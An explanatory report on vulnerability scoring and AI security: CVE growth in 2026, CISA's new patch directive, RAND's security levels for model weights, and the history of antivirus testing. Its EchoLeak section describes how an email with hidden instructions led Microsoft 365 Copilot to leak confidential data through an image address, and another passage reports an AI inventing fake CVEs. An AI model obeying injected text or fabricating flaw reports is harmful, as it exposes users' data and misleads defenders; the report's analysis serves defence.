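The inspectors expected just over 60,000 new CVEs in 2026, and FIRST had forecast 66,000. The total passed FIRST's forecast in September, according to DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026). *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 by 13 November. Another count put the total at 97,664, about twice the 48,150 for all of 2025.

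VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws. The website Zero Day Clock notes that part of it comes from the CVE Program allowing more organisations to issue CVE numbers. But serious flaws in major products have also increased. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 high and critical CVEs from notable organisations in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model to selected defenders.

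AI also produces reports of flaws that do not exist. Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, reports that the software company JFrog examined 55 CVEs from a single online repository and found that an AI had invented 54 of them. These fake entries still reached the NVD, and one had a severity score of 10. An analyst can answer all the CVSS questions from a written description without checking that the flaw exists.

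Estimates of how many flaws attackers exploit depend heavily on the definition. Google's researchers counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). VulnCheck's list had 1,363 entries for 2026 by mid-November, or about 1.4% of the year's CVEs, a share it calls stable. The sensors behind EPSS detected activity against around 12,000 flaws a month in 2025 (Jacobs, 2025, *Introducing EPSS Version 4*), but that figure includes old flaws and failed attempts. Unless a standard names a list, a requirement to fix "exploited vulnerabilities" could refer to any of these groups of flaws.

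Attackers also seem to be getting faster. VulnCheck reports that the median time between a flaw's publication and its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. If VulnCheck grouped flaws by publication date, part of the drop is an illusion, because recent flaws have not yet had time to be exploited late. The fastest cases matter more for setting a deadline. An AI agent from Hacktron AI found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, CVE-2026-1731, and Google saw a group of attackers using it within four days of disclosure. Five more groups followed within the week.

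In June, CISA (2026) replaced its 2019 directive, which based federal agencies' deadlines for fixing flaws on CVSS severity, and its 2021 directive, which created the known-exploited list. Under the new directive, the deadline depends on whether the system is reachable from the internet, whether the flaw is on CISA's list, whether an attacker can fully automate the attack, and how much control a successful attacker gains. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* reports that agencies have three days to fix the most dangerous flaws and must also check for signs of a break-in. Some low-risk flaws can wait until the system's next major upgrade.

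The directive refers to a list that CISA updates, so its requirements keep up with new attacks without anyone having to rewrite the directive. A flaw can have a new deadline the same day CISA adds it to the list. But CISA can add a flaw only after attackers have used it against someone and the attack has been noticed. The questions about automation and exposure partly make up for this, since an analyst can answer them on the day a flaw becomes public. EPSS, which is meant to predict exploitation, is not among the four criteria.

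### EchoLeak, a prompt injection with a CVE number

Flaws in AI products can receive CVE numbers too. The security company Aim Security found a well-known one, EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and files. The attacker sent an email with hidden instructions. When the user later asked Copilot about something related, Copilot retrieved the email along with confidential material and followed the instructions. It put the confidential data into the address of an image, and the user's browser sent the data out by trying to load the image. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers before Aim Security published its findings in June 2025, and said no customers had been affected.

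Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVSS score of 9.3. Its answers were that an attacker can strike over the network, with low complexity, without an account and without any action by the user. The attack also affects more than the vulnerable component itself, and it causes a high loss of confidentiality and a low loss of integrity. Version 3.1 of CVSS converts the first four answers into an exploitability of 3.89 and the others into an impact of 4.72. It multiplies the total by 1.08 because the attack reaches beyond the component:

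score = 1.08 × (3.89 + 4.72) = 9.3

Microsoft's answer that the attack requires no action by the user is debatable, because the user did not have to click on anything but did have to ask Copilot a question. If Microsoft had answered that user action was required, the score would have been 8.2, which is high instead of critical. If it had kept its original answer but decided that the attack stayed within one component and did not affect integrity, the score would have been 7.5.

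The score reflects that an outsider could steal a lot of data remotely, but it omits most of what matters in tests of AI agents. CVSS has only two levels of attack complexity, and the lower one means that an attacker can expect to succeed repeatedly. That suits a bug that works every time, but a prompt injection that fails once may work on a later attempt. The score also doesn't reflect how many confidential files a particular company had opened to Copilot. The CVE number covers one chain of steps, which Microsoft has blocked. Every such assistant still has the underlying weakness, which is that the model may follow instructions in text it was only meant to read.

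EPSS and CISA's list are even less useful here. The sensors that feed EPSS detect known attack patterns in traffic to ordinary servers, and they would not detect an injection written as ordinary text in an email to a Microsoft customer. Attackers could use injections like EchoLeak's every day without raising its EPSS score much. CISA's list requires evidence of exploitation, and there was none for EchoLeak. Customers also had nothing to prioritise, because Microsoft had already made the fix for them.

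### OWASP's score for AI agents

OWASP has proposed an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) to cover what CVSS omits. In the 2025 draft, version 0.5, an analyst starts with the CVSS score and then rates the agent on ten traits that can make a flaw more dangerous, such as how independently it acts, which tools it controls and whether it keeps memories between conversations. Each trait counts for 0, 0.5 or 1, so together they give a second score out of ten. The draft then combines the two:

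AIVSS = (CVSS score + agent score) ÷ 2 × threat multiplier

The multiplier lowers the result when nobody is known to have exploited the flaw. The traits are well chosen, since an injection does more harm when the agent can send money than when it can only summarise. A list of the traits could help a buyer who has never thought about an agent's memory.

The formula is harder to defend, because averaging lowers the score of any flaw whose CVSS score is higher than its agent score, even though the traits are supposed to make a flaw more dangerous. Suppose an analyst gives Copilot 4.5 out of 10 for its traits, because it could read a great deal but do little on its own. Even with a multiplier of 1, EchoLeak's score falls from 9.3 to 6.9, from critical to medium. Adding the traits together also assumes, without evidence, that a half-point of memory is worth the same as a half-point of control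 over tools. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of vulnerabilities, began making similar criticisms of CVSS in 2018. And if inspectors gave identical answers to the existing CVSS questions only 12% of the time, ten more questions of judgement are unlikely to make their scores more consistent.

AIVSS also describes the agent much more than its attackers. Nine of the ten traits could stay the same for years while criminals went from ignoring a technique to using it daily. Only the threat multiplier would change, and only if someone detected the attacks. EPSS could improve on CVSS because four organisations already had sensors on thousands of networks and were willing to share what they saw. A similar score for prompt injection would need AI developers and email providers to share their logs.

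## Security levels for protecting AI model weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts attackers who might try to steal AI models into five classes by budget, staff, time and access, and defines five security levels, one to stop each class. This approach starts from the attacker, whereas scores such as CVSS and EPSS mainly describe flaws. Leading AI laboratories now refer to RAND's levels in their safety policies.

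### What a thief would gain

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they contain most of what its developer paid for. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both long since superseded. A thief who copies the weights avoids that expense but still needs computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the structure that the weights fill in), which the weights may reveal. Running the model is cheap by comparison, at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words) by RAND's estimate.

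Theft also removes the model from its developer's control. A developer can monitor a paying customer's requests and close the account, but it can't do either to someone running a private copy. Google DeepMind (2025) pointed out that access to the weights lets people remove most safeguards. The developer also can't get the weights back. RAND knows of one leading model, and possibly a second, whose weights leaked permanently.

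The size of the weights helps the defender. An engineer can carry the architecture out of the building in their head, but the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. Suppose they fill two terabytes, and a hardware device limits everything that leaves the storage system to one megabit per second:

time to copy = 16 trillion bits ÷ 1 million bits per second = 16 million seconds, or about six months

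An intruder who had taken over all the software would still need to go unnoticed for half a year.

RAND's scheme covers only the theft or copying of weights. It leaves out sabotage, misuse through a company's normal service, and models whose developers have already published the weights.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls its classes "operational capacity" categories and numbers them OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions unchanged.

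| Class | People | Time | Budget for the operation | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateurs | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| 2. Professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Their own hacking infrastructure |
| 3. Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, or an insider's access |
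| 4. Standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100, in a range of professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover |
| 5. Top-priority operations by the leading cyber powers | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades |

Resources define each class, and the names in the first column are only examples. Insiders are an exception within class 3, because a disgruntled researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a crime syndicate but may already have access to the weights. RAND grouped the two because stopping either takes a similar investment, even though the controls only partly overlap.

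Each security level corresponds to the class with the same number, but the claims of protection are weaker at the higher levels. A level 1 system can "likely thwart" amateurs, and a level 4 system can likely thwart "most" standard operations by leading cyber powers. RAND says only that one "could plausibly" claim that a level 5 system would stop most top-priority operations.

Even a system that meets the requirements of its security level may not stay secure for long. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 class 4 operations a year. If a level 4 system had a 95% chance of stopping each one, and 20 independent operations targeted it, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

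### From an attacker to a list of controls

To work out what each level requires, RAND listed 38 ways of getting at the weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. It then asked experts to rate, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method in a single operation. The target was assumed to be an average technology company with level 1 security. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, though most commented on only a minority of the methods. The published scores are a rough centre of their opinions rather than a calculated average.

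RAND used the scores to help decide which security level each control belonged in. If only attacker classes 4 and 5 score above 1 for an attack method, the defence against it first appears at level 4. RAND found eight methods that were probably out of reach for the first three classes but feasible for class 4 or 5. It then adjusted the lists of controls with the experts, partly so that one failed control would not expose the weights. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

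| Level | Some controls on the weights | Independent layers of security | Outside standard it draws on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep them inside the company and encrypt them where practical | – | – |
| 2 | Store them only on servers and log all sensitive access | – | NIST's framework for secure software development |
| 3 | Keep copies in central, restricted storage, and let staff use them only through software that makes copying harder | 2 | NIST SP 800-171, for contractors that hold sensitive government data |
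| 4 | Isolate the storage and limit its output rate in hardware | 4 | FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest general baseline for cloud services |
| 5 | Keep them on a completely isolated network, except for production use | 8 | Protection equivalent to that for top-secret compartmented information |

RAND describes these lists as benchmarks to inform security teams, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2, but their views on the top two levels ranged from the claim that level 3 controls would stop any attacker to the claim that no system could seriously hinder a class 5 operation. They also disagreed about limits on output rate, which some considered extremely useful and others considered ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. A company that has implemented every level 4 control has therefore followed a reasonable synthesis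 of expert opinion, but nobody has shown that those controls stop a class 4 attacker.

### What the laboratories promise

Most leading laboratories publish a safety policy stating which safeguards they will adopt as their models become more dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 developers with such policies, including OpenAI, Meta and Cohere. Anthropic and Google are among those that use RAND's security levels.

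Google attached recommended security levels to its models' capabilities in February 2025. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* reserved level 4 for models that could fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. Version 3.1, published in April 2026, raised the standard for models that people could misuse to "Security Level 2+", according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in the newsletter Frontier Risk. This level is RAND's level 2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers outside government.

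RAND puts those two groups in class 3, so level 2+ covers at least part of what level 3 is for. An outsider can't tell from the name how much of level 3 Google has adopted. The same analysis criticises the framework for relying on Google's own judgement, with limited outside accountability.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026), released in February, made some safeguards, including one of RAND's security levels, depend on what competitors do. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that under the old policy, the company would pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Anthropic now argues that some of those commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because a cautious company that fell behind would leave the lead to less cautious ones.

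In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's models keep the protections of ASL-3, the third step on the company's own scale, and that these must now cover insider threats. Anthropic also recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive, citing RAND's level 4. The current version of the policy, 3.4, took effect in July 2026 and still lists the industry recommendations in a separate section.

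Google has similarly argued that security works only if the whole industry adopts it. The argument has some merit, because a thief choosing among three laboratories with equally capable models will target the one with weak security. But it also gives every company a reason to wait for the others, and a foreign intelligence service benefits from the delay whatever its cause.

### Writing a standard for level 5

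RAND concluded in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025, wants US laboratories to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to level 5 within about six months of deciding to. It does not expect them to work at that level all the time. The group acknowledges on its page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current industry best practice falls short of level 5.

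*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) came out in March 2026 as a first draft, version 0.1. It keeps RAND's class 5 as its threat baseline, meaning an attack operation with 1,000 people, years of work and a budget of up to $1 billion. It presents its controls as additions to NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, so a company that already follows the catalogue can see what is new.

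The draft would put a laboratory's most sensitive work on a network with no outside connection. Within that network, the weights would sit in "enclaves". Each enclave would be in a single building and run only approved code. A physical limit on the data leaving each enclave would prevent theft even if other defences failed. Staff would need the highest of five grades of vetting to enter the protected areas unescorted, and would have to work there in pairs.

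Some of these requirements conflict with how laboratories work now. Companies may train a model across several sites, which means moving huge amounts of data between them. Under the draft, any transfer too large for the limited connection would have to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make training across sites infeasible, and they ask for evidence on whether encrypted long-distance links could be safe enough. They also don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

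Version 0.1 concentrates on requirements that take years to meet, such as those for buildings and chips. Current AI chips do not fully qualify. The protections in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend partly on a separate processor, and commercial chip makers leave physical attacks out of their threat models. RAND has published a design for *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, which run trained models, and says companies could build them today with proven technology. But the design requires limited connectivity and fixed software, so RAND recommends it for pilot projects and uses such as national security and emergency response.

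Some of the people who shaped the draft have an interest in looser rules, and others in stricter ones. The acknowledgements name the security chief of OpenAI, a deputy security chief of Anthropic and a former security chief of Google DeepMind. Their companies would bear the cost of strict rules. The acknowledgements also name two employees of the auditing firm Irregular, whose co-founder Dan Lahav was an author of RAND's 2024 report. The draft is demanding enough that the laboratories don't seem to have weakened it much, although a strict text is easy to agree to while nobody has to comply with it.

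Gekker and colleagues want standards to cover the other advanced levels in similar detail, specifying which technical controls, access policies and monitoring each level requires, when each level applies, and how an organisation can verify that it complies. Verification is the least resolved of these. The SL5 draft adapts US government rules for secure facilities, but makes a company's own chief security officer or site security manager the accrediting authority, so a laboratory could declare its own building fit for level 5.

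### How cheaper attacks move the baseline

RAND gives each class of attacker a fixed budget, but what that budget buys can change. In the proposal *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's scheme, expects AI models to make less-resourced attackers increasingly capable. RAND's 2024 scores describe what was feasible at the time, and RAND warned that some might change substantially.

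Suppose that stealing the weights from a certain level 3 system costs $10 million at the start of 2027. Class 4 can afford this and class 3, with $1 million, cannot. If AI makes the operation steadily cheaper, then

number of halvings = log₂(10 million ÷ 1 million) = 3.3

time until class 3 can afford it = 3.3 × time for the cost to halve

The date depends heavily on the halving time, and all four halving times below are assumptions. The last column shows the same calculation for an operation whose cost falls from $1 billion to $10 million, which takes 6.6 halvings.

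| Assumed halving time | A $10 million attack costs $1 million by | A $1 billion attack costs $10 million by |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | August 2028 | April 2030 |
| 8 months | March 2029 | June 2031 |
| 12 months | April 2030 | August 2033 |
| 24 months | August 2033 | April 2040 |

Halving times like these are not unusual in AI. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research showing that the computing power needed for a language model to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. But that rate measures progress in building models, and the cost of a break-in may fall faster or more slowly.

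RAND assumes that class 4 attackers have ten times the budget of class 3 attackers, and that class 5 attackers have a hundred times the budget of class 4. If all attacks got cheaper at the same rate, level 3 would therefore become outdated well before level 4. This is a problem because level 3 is the highest level that most companies could reach without reorganising their work.

The sum also assumes that every part of the cost falls. AI may do little to reduce what an attacker spends on bribes, equipment or a front company. If a part F of the original cost C stays fixed and the rest halves every T months, then after t months

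cost = F + (C − F) × 2^(−t/T)

If C is $10 million and F is $500,000, reaching $1 million takes 4.2 halvings instead of 3.3. With a halving time of 12 months, the date is then the spring of 2031 instead of 2030. If F is $2 million, the cost never falls to $1 million, however good AI becomes at hacking. A good estimate of the fixed part would therefore be at least as useful as a better forecast of AI progress.

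RAND itself is wary of estimating what attacks cost. An intelligence service builds tools and access once and uses them many times, so another operation may cost the service far less than it would cost a newcomer. If the $10 million in the example is the cost to such a service, a criminal group starting from nothing might have to spend $50 million, and that cost would have to halve 5.6 times to reach $1 million.

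Cheaper attacks also let attackers in the same class make more attempts. If the price of an operation falls from $10 million to $1 million, a group with $10 million can run ten operations instead of one. If each has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success rises from 5% to about 40%.

### What hacking tests can say about attackers

There is strong evidence that AI is getting better at hacking. Two OpenAI models have attacked their way through the hardest simulated network that the UK AI Security Institute uses to test this ability.

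Evidence also comes from real software, where Emberson counted a jump in serious flaws in June 2026. The count covers flaws that people found and disclosed, with or without AI. The jump is directly relevant to RAND's scheme, which requires four independent layers of security at level 4 partly because a state may hold large numbers of flaws that nobody else knows about. If AI lets a criminal group build a similar stock, the argument for four layers also applies to level 3.

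Attacks have not increased as fast as discoveries. The Google researchers counted newly disclosed flaws that attackers exploited and found about two thirds more per month in the first eight months of 2026 than in 2025. The count includes only attacks that someone noticed, and it doesn't show how much of the rise was due to AI.

None of these results shows that a $1 million attacker can now do what took $10 million in 2024. A RAND score combines three conditions: the target has the weakness, the attacker can exploit it, and the attacker is willing to do so despite the cost and risk. A hacking test mainly addresses the second. Of RAND's 38 methods, 12 involve physical access or the use of people, such as bribery and extortion, which a simulated network can't measure. The attacker classes also include advantages other than skill, such as the legal cover that a state gives its own hackers.

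A simulated target may also be easier to attack than a real laboratory. Unless the test includes a given level's controls and defenders who respond to alarms, a successful attack shows little about whether that level still stops the attackers it was designed to stop. A test could also understate the threat, since a real attacker can combine AI with human experts and spend months on the attack.

A more useful test would give a red team the budget and time of one class of attacker, let it use current AI tools and have it attack a copy of a system protected at the matching security level. Gekker and colleagues call for specifications for red teaming "calibrated" to particular adversaries, and RAND's level 3 already requires red teaming by a well-funded, elite outside team. At class 3, such a test would cost up to $1 million, far less than training a leading model. Nobody will spend $1 billion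 to test level 5, so judgements about it will still depend on expert opinion and tests of single components.

### Redefining the attackers or raising the controls

If AI makes attackers more capable for the same money, the scheme's maintainers could either redefine the classes or keep them and require stronger controls. RAND's wording allows either. RAND defines class 3 as operations "comparable to" those of ten experienced professionals with up to $1 million. Suppose ten criminals with AI agents can do the work of 100 experts. They would still fit class 3 by budget and headcount, though their capability would be close to class 4. The definition doesn't specify whether the ten professionals have AI tools or, if so, from what year.

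Redefining the classes would mean lowering their budgets, so that class 4 might begin at a few hundred thousand dollars. The controls at each level would stay the same, so a laboratory that had just spent three years on a level 4 data centre would still meet level 4. This suits slow investments in buildings and chips. People with access to intelligence about real attackers could also make the correction in one place, without rewriting hundreds of requirements.

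The drawback is that existing promises would lose value even if companies kept them. A company that had committed to level 3 to stop crime syndicates would still be at level 3 after the more capable syndicates had moved into class 4. Every safety policy that names a level would need a new number, and the companies that write those policies would have a reason to delay the change.

Keeping the same attacker classes and raising the controls preserves each level's meaning, so level 3 would always stop a gang with $1 million. RAND's method already allows this, since experts can rescore the 38 attack methods. If an attack method's score for class 3 rises from 1 to 2, the defence against it moves from level 4 down to level 3. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have shown that repeating the exercise is practical. They used the same classes and type of scoring to set levels for protecting algorithmic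 insights, the research know-how behind a model.

If a level's requirements rise as attackers improve, a company can fall from level 3 to level 2 without changing anything. Adding monitoring or giving fewer people access takes months, but a shielded building or a new kind of chip takes years. If a regulator raised the requirements for buildings and chips every year, few companies would ever comply. Nuclear regulators face a similar problem when they change the attacker that a power plant must withstand.

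The case for keeping the attacker classes is stronger, because people outside the industry can understand a promise to stop a gang with a $1 million budget but can't judge a list of controls. Each class would then need a date and a statement of which AI tools the attacker has. The attacker budgets in RAND's classes have not changed since 2024. If costs had halved every eight months since then, an operation that cost $10 million in mid-2024 would have cost about $1.25 million by mid-2026.

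Because some controls take years to build, a company planning a data centre for 2030 should choose walls, chips and a network that can withstand the class of attacker above the one it worries about today. The SL5 Task Force similarly starts with controls that laboratories could not add later at short notice. Some of these controls also remain useful as breaking in becomes cheaper. At a limit of one megabit per second, copying two terabytes takes six months, whether the attacker spent $10 million or $1 million to get in.

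## Tests of security products: the WildList and MITRE's evaluations

RAND's security levels depend on expert judgement about attacks that would be expensive to stage. Testing antivirus software against attacks is much cheaper, and testers have published regular results since the 1990s. The companies that make the software helped supply, fund and design many of these tests, so the history of the tests covers both staleness and vendor capture.

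### A list of viruses that people had actually caught

By the early 1990s, researchers knew of thousands of computer viruses, but most existed only in their collections. Joe Wells, an antivirus researcher, started the WildList in 1993 to record the few that were infecting real computers. *The WildList—Still Useful?*, a critical 1999 paper by Bontchev, describes how it worked. Volunteer reporters around the world sent in samples of viruses they had received from infected users. Viruses sent in by two or more reporters went on the main part of the list, and those sent in by only one went on a second part, which testers generally ignored. When the paper came out, the list had two or three hundred viruses, out of more than 43,000 known.

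Several certification bodies based their tests on the WildList. The best-known certificate was the VB100, which the magazine Virus Bulletin introduced in 1998, according to ESET (2008), an antivirus company. To earn it, a product had to detect every virus in the WildList test set without flagging any harmless file.

In 2007, a Microsoft researcher called WildList tests easy to pass. Yet eWeek reported that 17 of 37 products failed a VB100 test on Windows Vista, including those of McAfee, Sophos and Trend Micro. Both can be true, because a single miss meant failure. Suppose a product has a 99.9% chance of detecting each virus, independently of the others. Against the 678 entries on the April 2008 list,

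probability of detecting all of them = 0.999^678 = 51%

Even a very good product could therefore fail about half the time, so a single pass or fail was weak evidence of its quality. A long run of passes or of fails was stronger evidence.

### Why reporters missed common viruses

Many of the reporters worked for antivirus companies or their partners. Bontchev, who was one of them, warned that this biased the list in several ways. Users mostly contacted a company when its product had failed to deal with a virus, so a common virus that every product removed could seem to have died out. The researcher Alan Solomon tested this by releasing a version of his product that could no longer remove an old virus called Cascade. Reports of Cascade had almost stopped, but many came in after the release.

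Another virus, Groov, sent a file to the website of Bontchev's employer each time it spread. The company received several hundred thousand of these files, which suggested tens of thousands of infected computers. But only two users sent in a sample of the virus, so Bontchev could make only two valid reports to the WildList.

Companies could also keep quiet about viruses their products missed. In 1998, the editor of Virus Bulletin knew of hundreds of sites infected with a virus called ColdApe, because each copy sent him a taunting email. Many of the victims were customers of large antivirus companies, yet none of those companies' reporters had submitted it. Bontchev took this as a sign that some vendors avoided reporting viruses their current products did not detect. The evidence is suggestive, but users' failure to send samples could partly explain the lack of reports.

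The list still relied mostly on the industry in early 2008, according to figures published by Panda Security, a Spanish antivirus company. From January to May, companies supplied 95% of the roughly 14,600 submissions that made it onto the lists, and two independent reporters supplied the other 5%. Panda supplied 22% of the total, McAfee supplied two samples, and Kaspersky and F-Secure supplied none.

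### Late, short and without Trojans

In May 2007, antivirus researchers and testers met in Reykjavik. *AV industry commments on anti-malware testing* (Abrams, 2007) reported almost unanimous agreement there that the WildList no longer measured how well a product protected its users. Myles Jordan of Microsoft said that the industry had kept the list because the tests were easy.

Marx and Dessmann (2007) published the most detailed criticism that September, in *The WildList Is Dead, Long Live the WildList!*. They worked for AV-Test, a rival testing company, but based much of their case on the list's own records. The list accepted only malware that copied itself, such as viruses and worms, but criminals had largely switched to Trojan horses, which pose as harmless programs and steal passwords or bank details. By Panda's count, Trojans made up 83% of new malware in the first half of 2007, and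 worms 8%.

Marx and Dessmann also compared the WildList's rules with Microsoft's lists of common threats. Eight of the ten most active email threats could have qualified for the WildList, but only one of the ten most common threats that Microsoft's products blocked on users' computers could have. The list therefore covered email worms well, but most of these were years old, and even outdated products would stop them.

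The list was also slow to come out. The edition for May 2007 appeared 40 days after the end of the month, when a virus reported on 1 May was already 70 days old. Many testers used a list that was three months old, to give companies time to add detection for any viruses they had missed. By the time of the test, samples could be five months old.

The WildList had grown by an average of 13 entries a month since 1995, while AV-Test was receiving about 225,000 new malicious files a month. That comparison exaggerates the gap because many files were slight variants of the same program, but Marx and Dessmann still thought 100 to 1,000 new entries a month would have been reasonable. Only 11 of the 84 listed reporters had anything to report in May 2007.

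They proposed accepting every kind of malware, taking samples automatically from sensors, and publishing weekly or even daily. They also suggested testing copies of each product saved at the end of the month in which the viruses were spreading. Such a test would measure whether products protected users at the time, whereas the existing tests measured whether companies had caught up after receiving the samples.

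### Trend Micro leaves and the testers reply

Panda already stayed out of the VB100, and in June 2008 Trend Micro said it would leave too. The Register's *Trend withdraws from 'irrelevant' VB100 anti-virus test* (2008) quotes Trend Micro's technology chief, Raimund Genes, calling the VB100 a "20th Century test". Virus Bulletin tested products without an internet connection and did not assess whether they could recognise malware by its behaviour. To pass, products also had to keep detecting old viruses. eWeek's *The Anti-Malware Certification Problem* gave the example of a Windows 95 virus that almost certainly could not run on the versions of Windows used in certification.

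SC Media's *Trend Micro to boycott security tests* reports that Trend Micro had entered two of the previous five VB100 tests and failed both. Genes told The Register that the company would have made the same criticisms if it had passed, but conceded to SC Media that cynics who attributed the criticisms to resentment over failing were "slightly right". The criticisms were sound whatever the motive, and Marx and Dessmann had made many of them the year before. iTnews' *Symantec pledges support to VB100 tests* reports that Symantec stayed in the test and defended the list, arguing that no perfect set of samples exists.

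Virus Bulletin's technical consultant, Hawes (2008), answered the critics in the editorial *A commitment to quality and reliability*. Hawes argued that the WildList was a small set of threats certain to be affecting real users, and had never been meant to cover all malware. Any competent company should detect every threat on the list, and the VB100 measured whether it could do so test after test. Landesman (2007), in *The wild WildList*, had also argued that a simple certificate helped ordinary users tell real products from the fake antivirus programs that criminals were selling.

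This is a good defence of the VB100 as a minimum requirement, but companies advertised it as more than that. The announcement of ESET's fiftieth award said that its product "Detects 100 Percent of Viruses, Worms and Bots with Zero False Positives", which a buyer could easily take to mean all viruses. Bontchev had recommended that buyers rule out a product that failed and treat a pass as showing only that a product was worth considering.

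The WildList Organization eventually dropped the rule that malware had to copy itself to be listed. It formally released an extended list in August 2011, four years after almost everyone at the Reykjavik meeting had agreed on the problem. Cyren, a security company, reported that future VB100 tests would use the extended list.

### A standard for testers and an antitrust suit

Vendors and testers founded the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) in 2008, partly in response to these disputes. Its members included Trend Micro and Virus Bulletin. AMTSO published its first draft guidelines that August, and in May 2018 its members adopted a formal standard. Under the standard, testers could choose their own methods but had to disclose their test plans to vendors in advance.

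NSS Labs, a testing company and a member of AMTSO, sued AMTSO and the vendors CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET in September 2018. According to *NSS Labs, Inc. v. CrowdStrike, Inc. et al* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2019), the company alleged that vendors met in February 2017 and agreed to have AMTSO adopt a standard, then to refuse to deal with any tester that did not follow it. NSS Labs said that advance notice of a test would let vendors adjust their products to the attacks in it and so "cheat". It also alleged that vendors used licence terms to forbid comparative testing.

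The defendants answered that the standard was voluntary and had a legitimate purpose. According to its foreword, tests were more likely to be fair if testers and vendors communicated, and opaque tests wasted money that vendors could spend on research. ESET pointed out that it had voted against the standard. NSS Labs' lawyer replied that ESET had wanted a stricter standard, but this claim was not in the complaint.

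AMTSO also claimed protection under a 2004 law on standards bodies. US courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal without weighing their benefits. The 2004 law exempts standards bodies from this rule only if their procedures balance the interests involved. In its *Statement of Interest of the United States*, filed in June 2019, the U.S. Department of Justice urged the court not to assume that AMTSO qualified. AMTSO had conceded that vendors outnumbered testers among its members. The department cited the Office of Management and Budget's circular on voluntary consensus standards, under which no single interest should dominate.

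The department also warned that a high voting threshold does not guarantee balance. In a body of 40 vendors and 10 testers, for example, the vendors have 80% of the votes. If a standard needs 70%, they can adopt one that every tester opposes. The department took no position on whether the vendors had conspired.

In August 2019, the judge dismissed the complaint but allowed NSS Labs to amend it. The complaint contained no facts suggesting that ESET or AMTSO had joined a conspiracy (Symantec had not challenged the conspiracy allegation at this stage), and it did not show how much of the market the defendants controlled. NSS Labs had also said that it was still testing products without giving notice, which made it hard to argue that the standard itself had harmed the company. The judge did not decide whether the 2004 law protected AMTSO.

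NSS Labs filed an amended complaint in October, according to Wilson Sonsini, the law firm that represented Symantec. NSS Labs dropped the case in December, the day before it was due to answer the defendants' new motions to dismiss. NSS Labs (2019) described this as a dismissal without prejudice, which left it free to sue again. Docket Navigator's *Antitrust Report* (2020) records that the court refused AMTSO's request for legal fees in April 2020. No court decided whether the vendors had conspired.

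An earlier dispute raised the question of how far testers should work without vendors' cooperation. CrowdStrike sued NSS Labs in February 2017 to stop it from publishing results for CrowdStrike's product. CyberScoop's *NSS Labs files antitrust suit against multiple cybersecurity vendors* (2018) reports that a judge refused to block publication. According to TechTarget, NSS Labs retracted the results under a later settlement, admitted that they were incomplete and apologised. Vendors can therefore have good reason to check how a tester has set up their product. A tester could allow this by disclosing the settings, timetable and appeals procedure while keeping the attacks secret.

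### Replaying a named attacker

MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations instead use its catalogue of hackers' behaviour. They test products that monitor a company's computers for signs of a break-in. Each round uses the methods of one or more real groups of attackers, such as the criminal group FIN7. Vendors volunteer and pay to take part.

Trifiletti's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* describes how MITRE tests products. Analysts study public reports on the attack group being imitated and break its methods down into ATT&CK techniques. A red team then builds similar tools and carries out a complete attack on a simulated company network. Other specialists work out which steps a product should be able to detect and what evidence each step leaves. MITRE publishes what each product detected but does not rank the products or name a winner.

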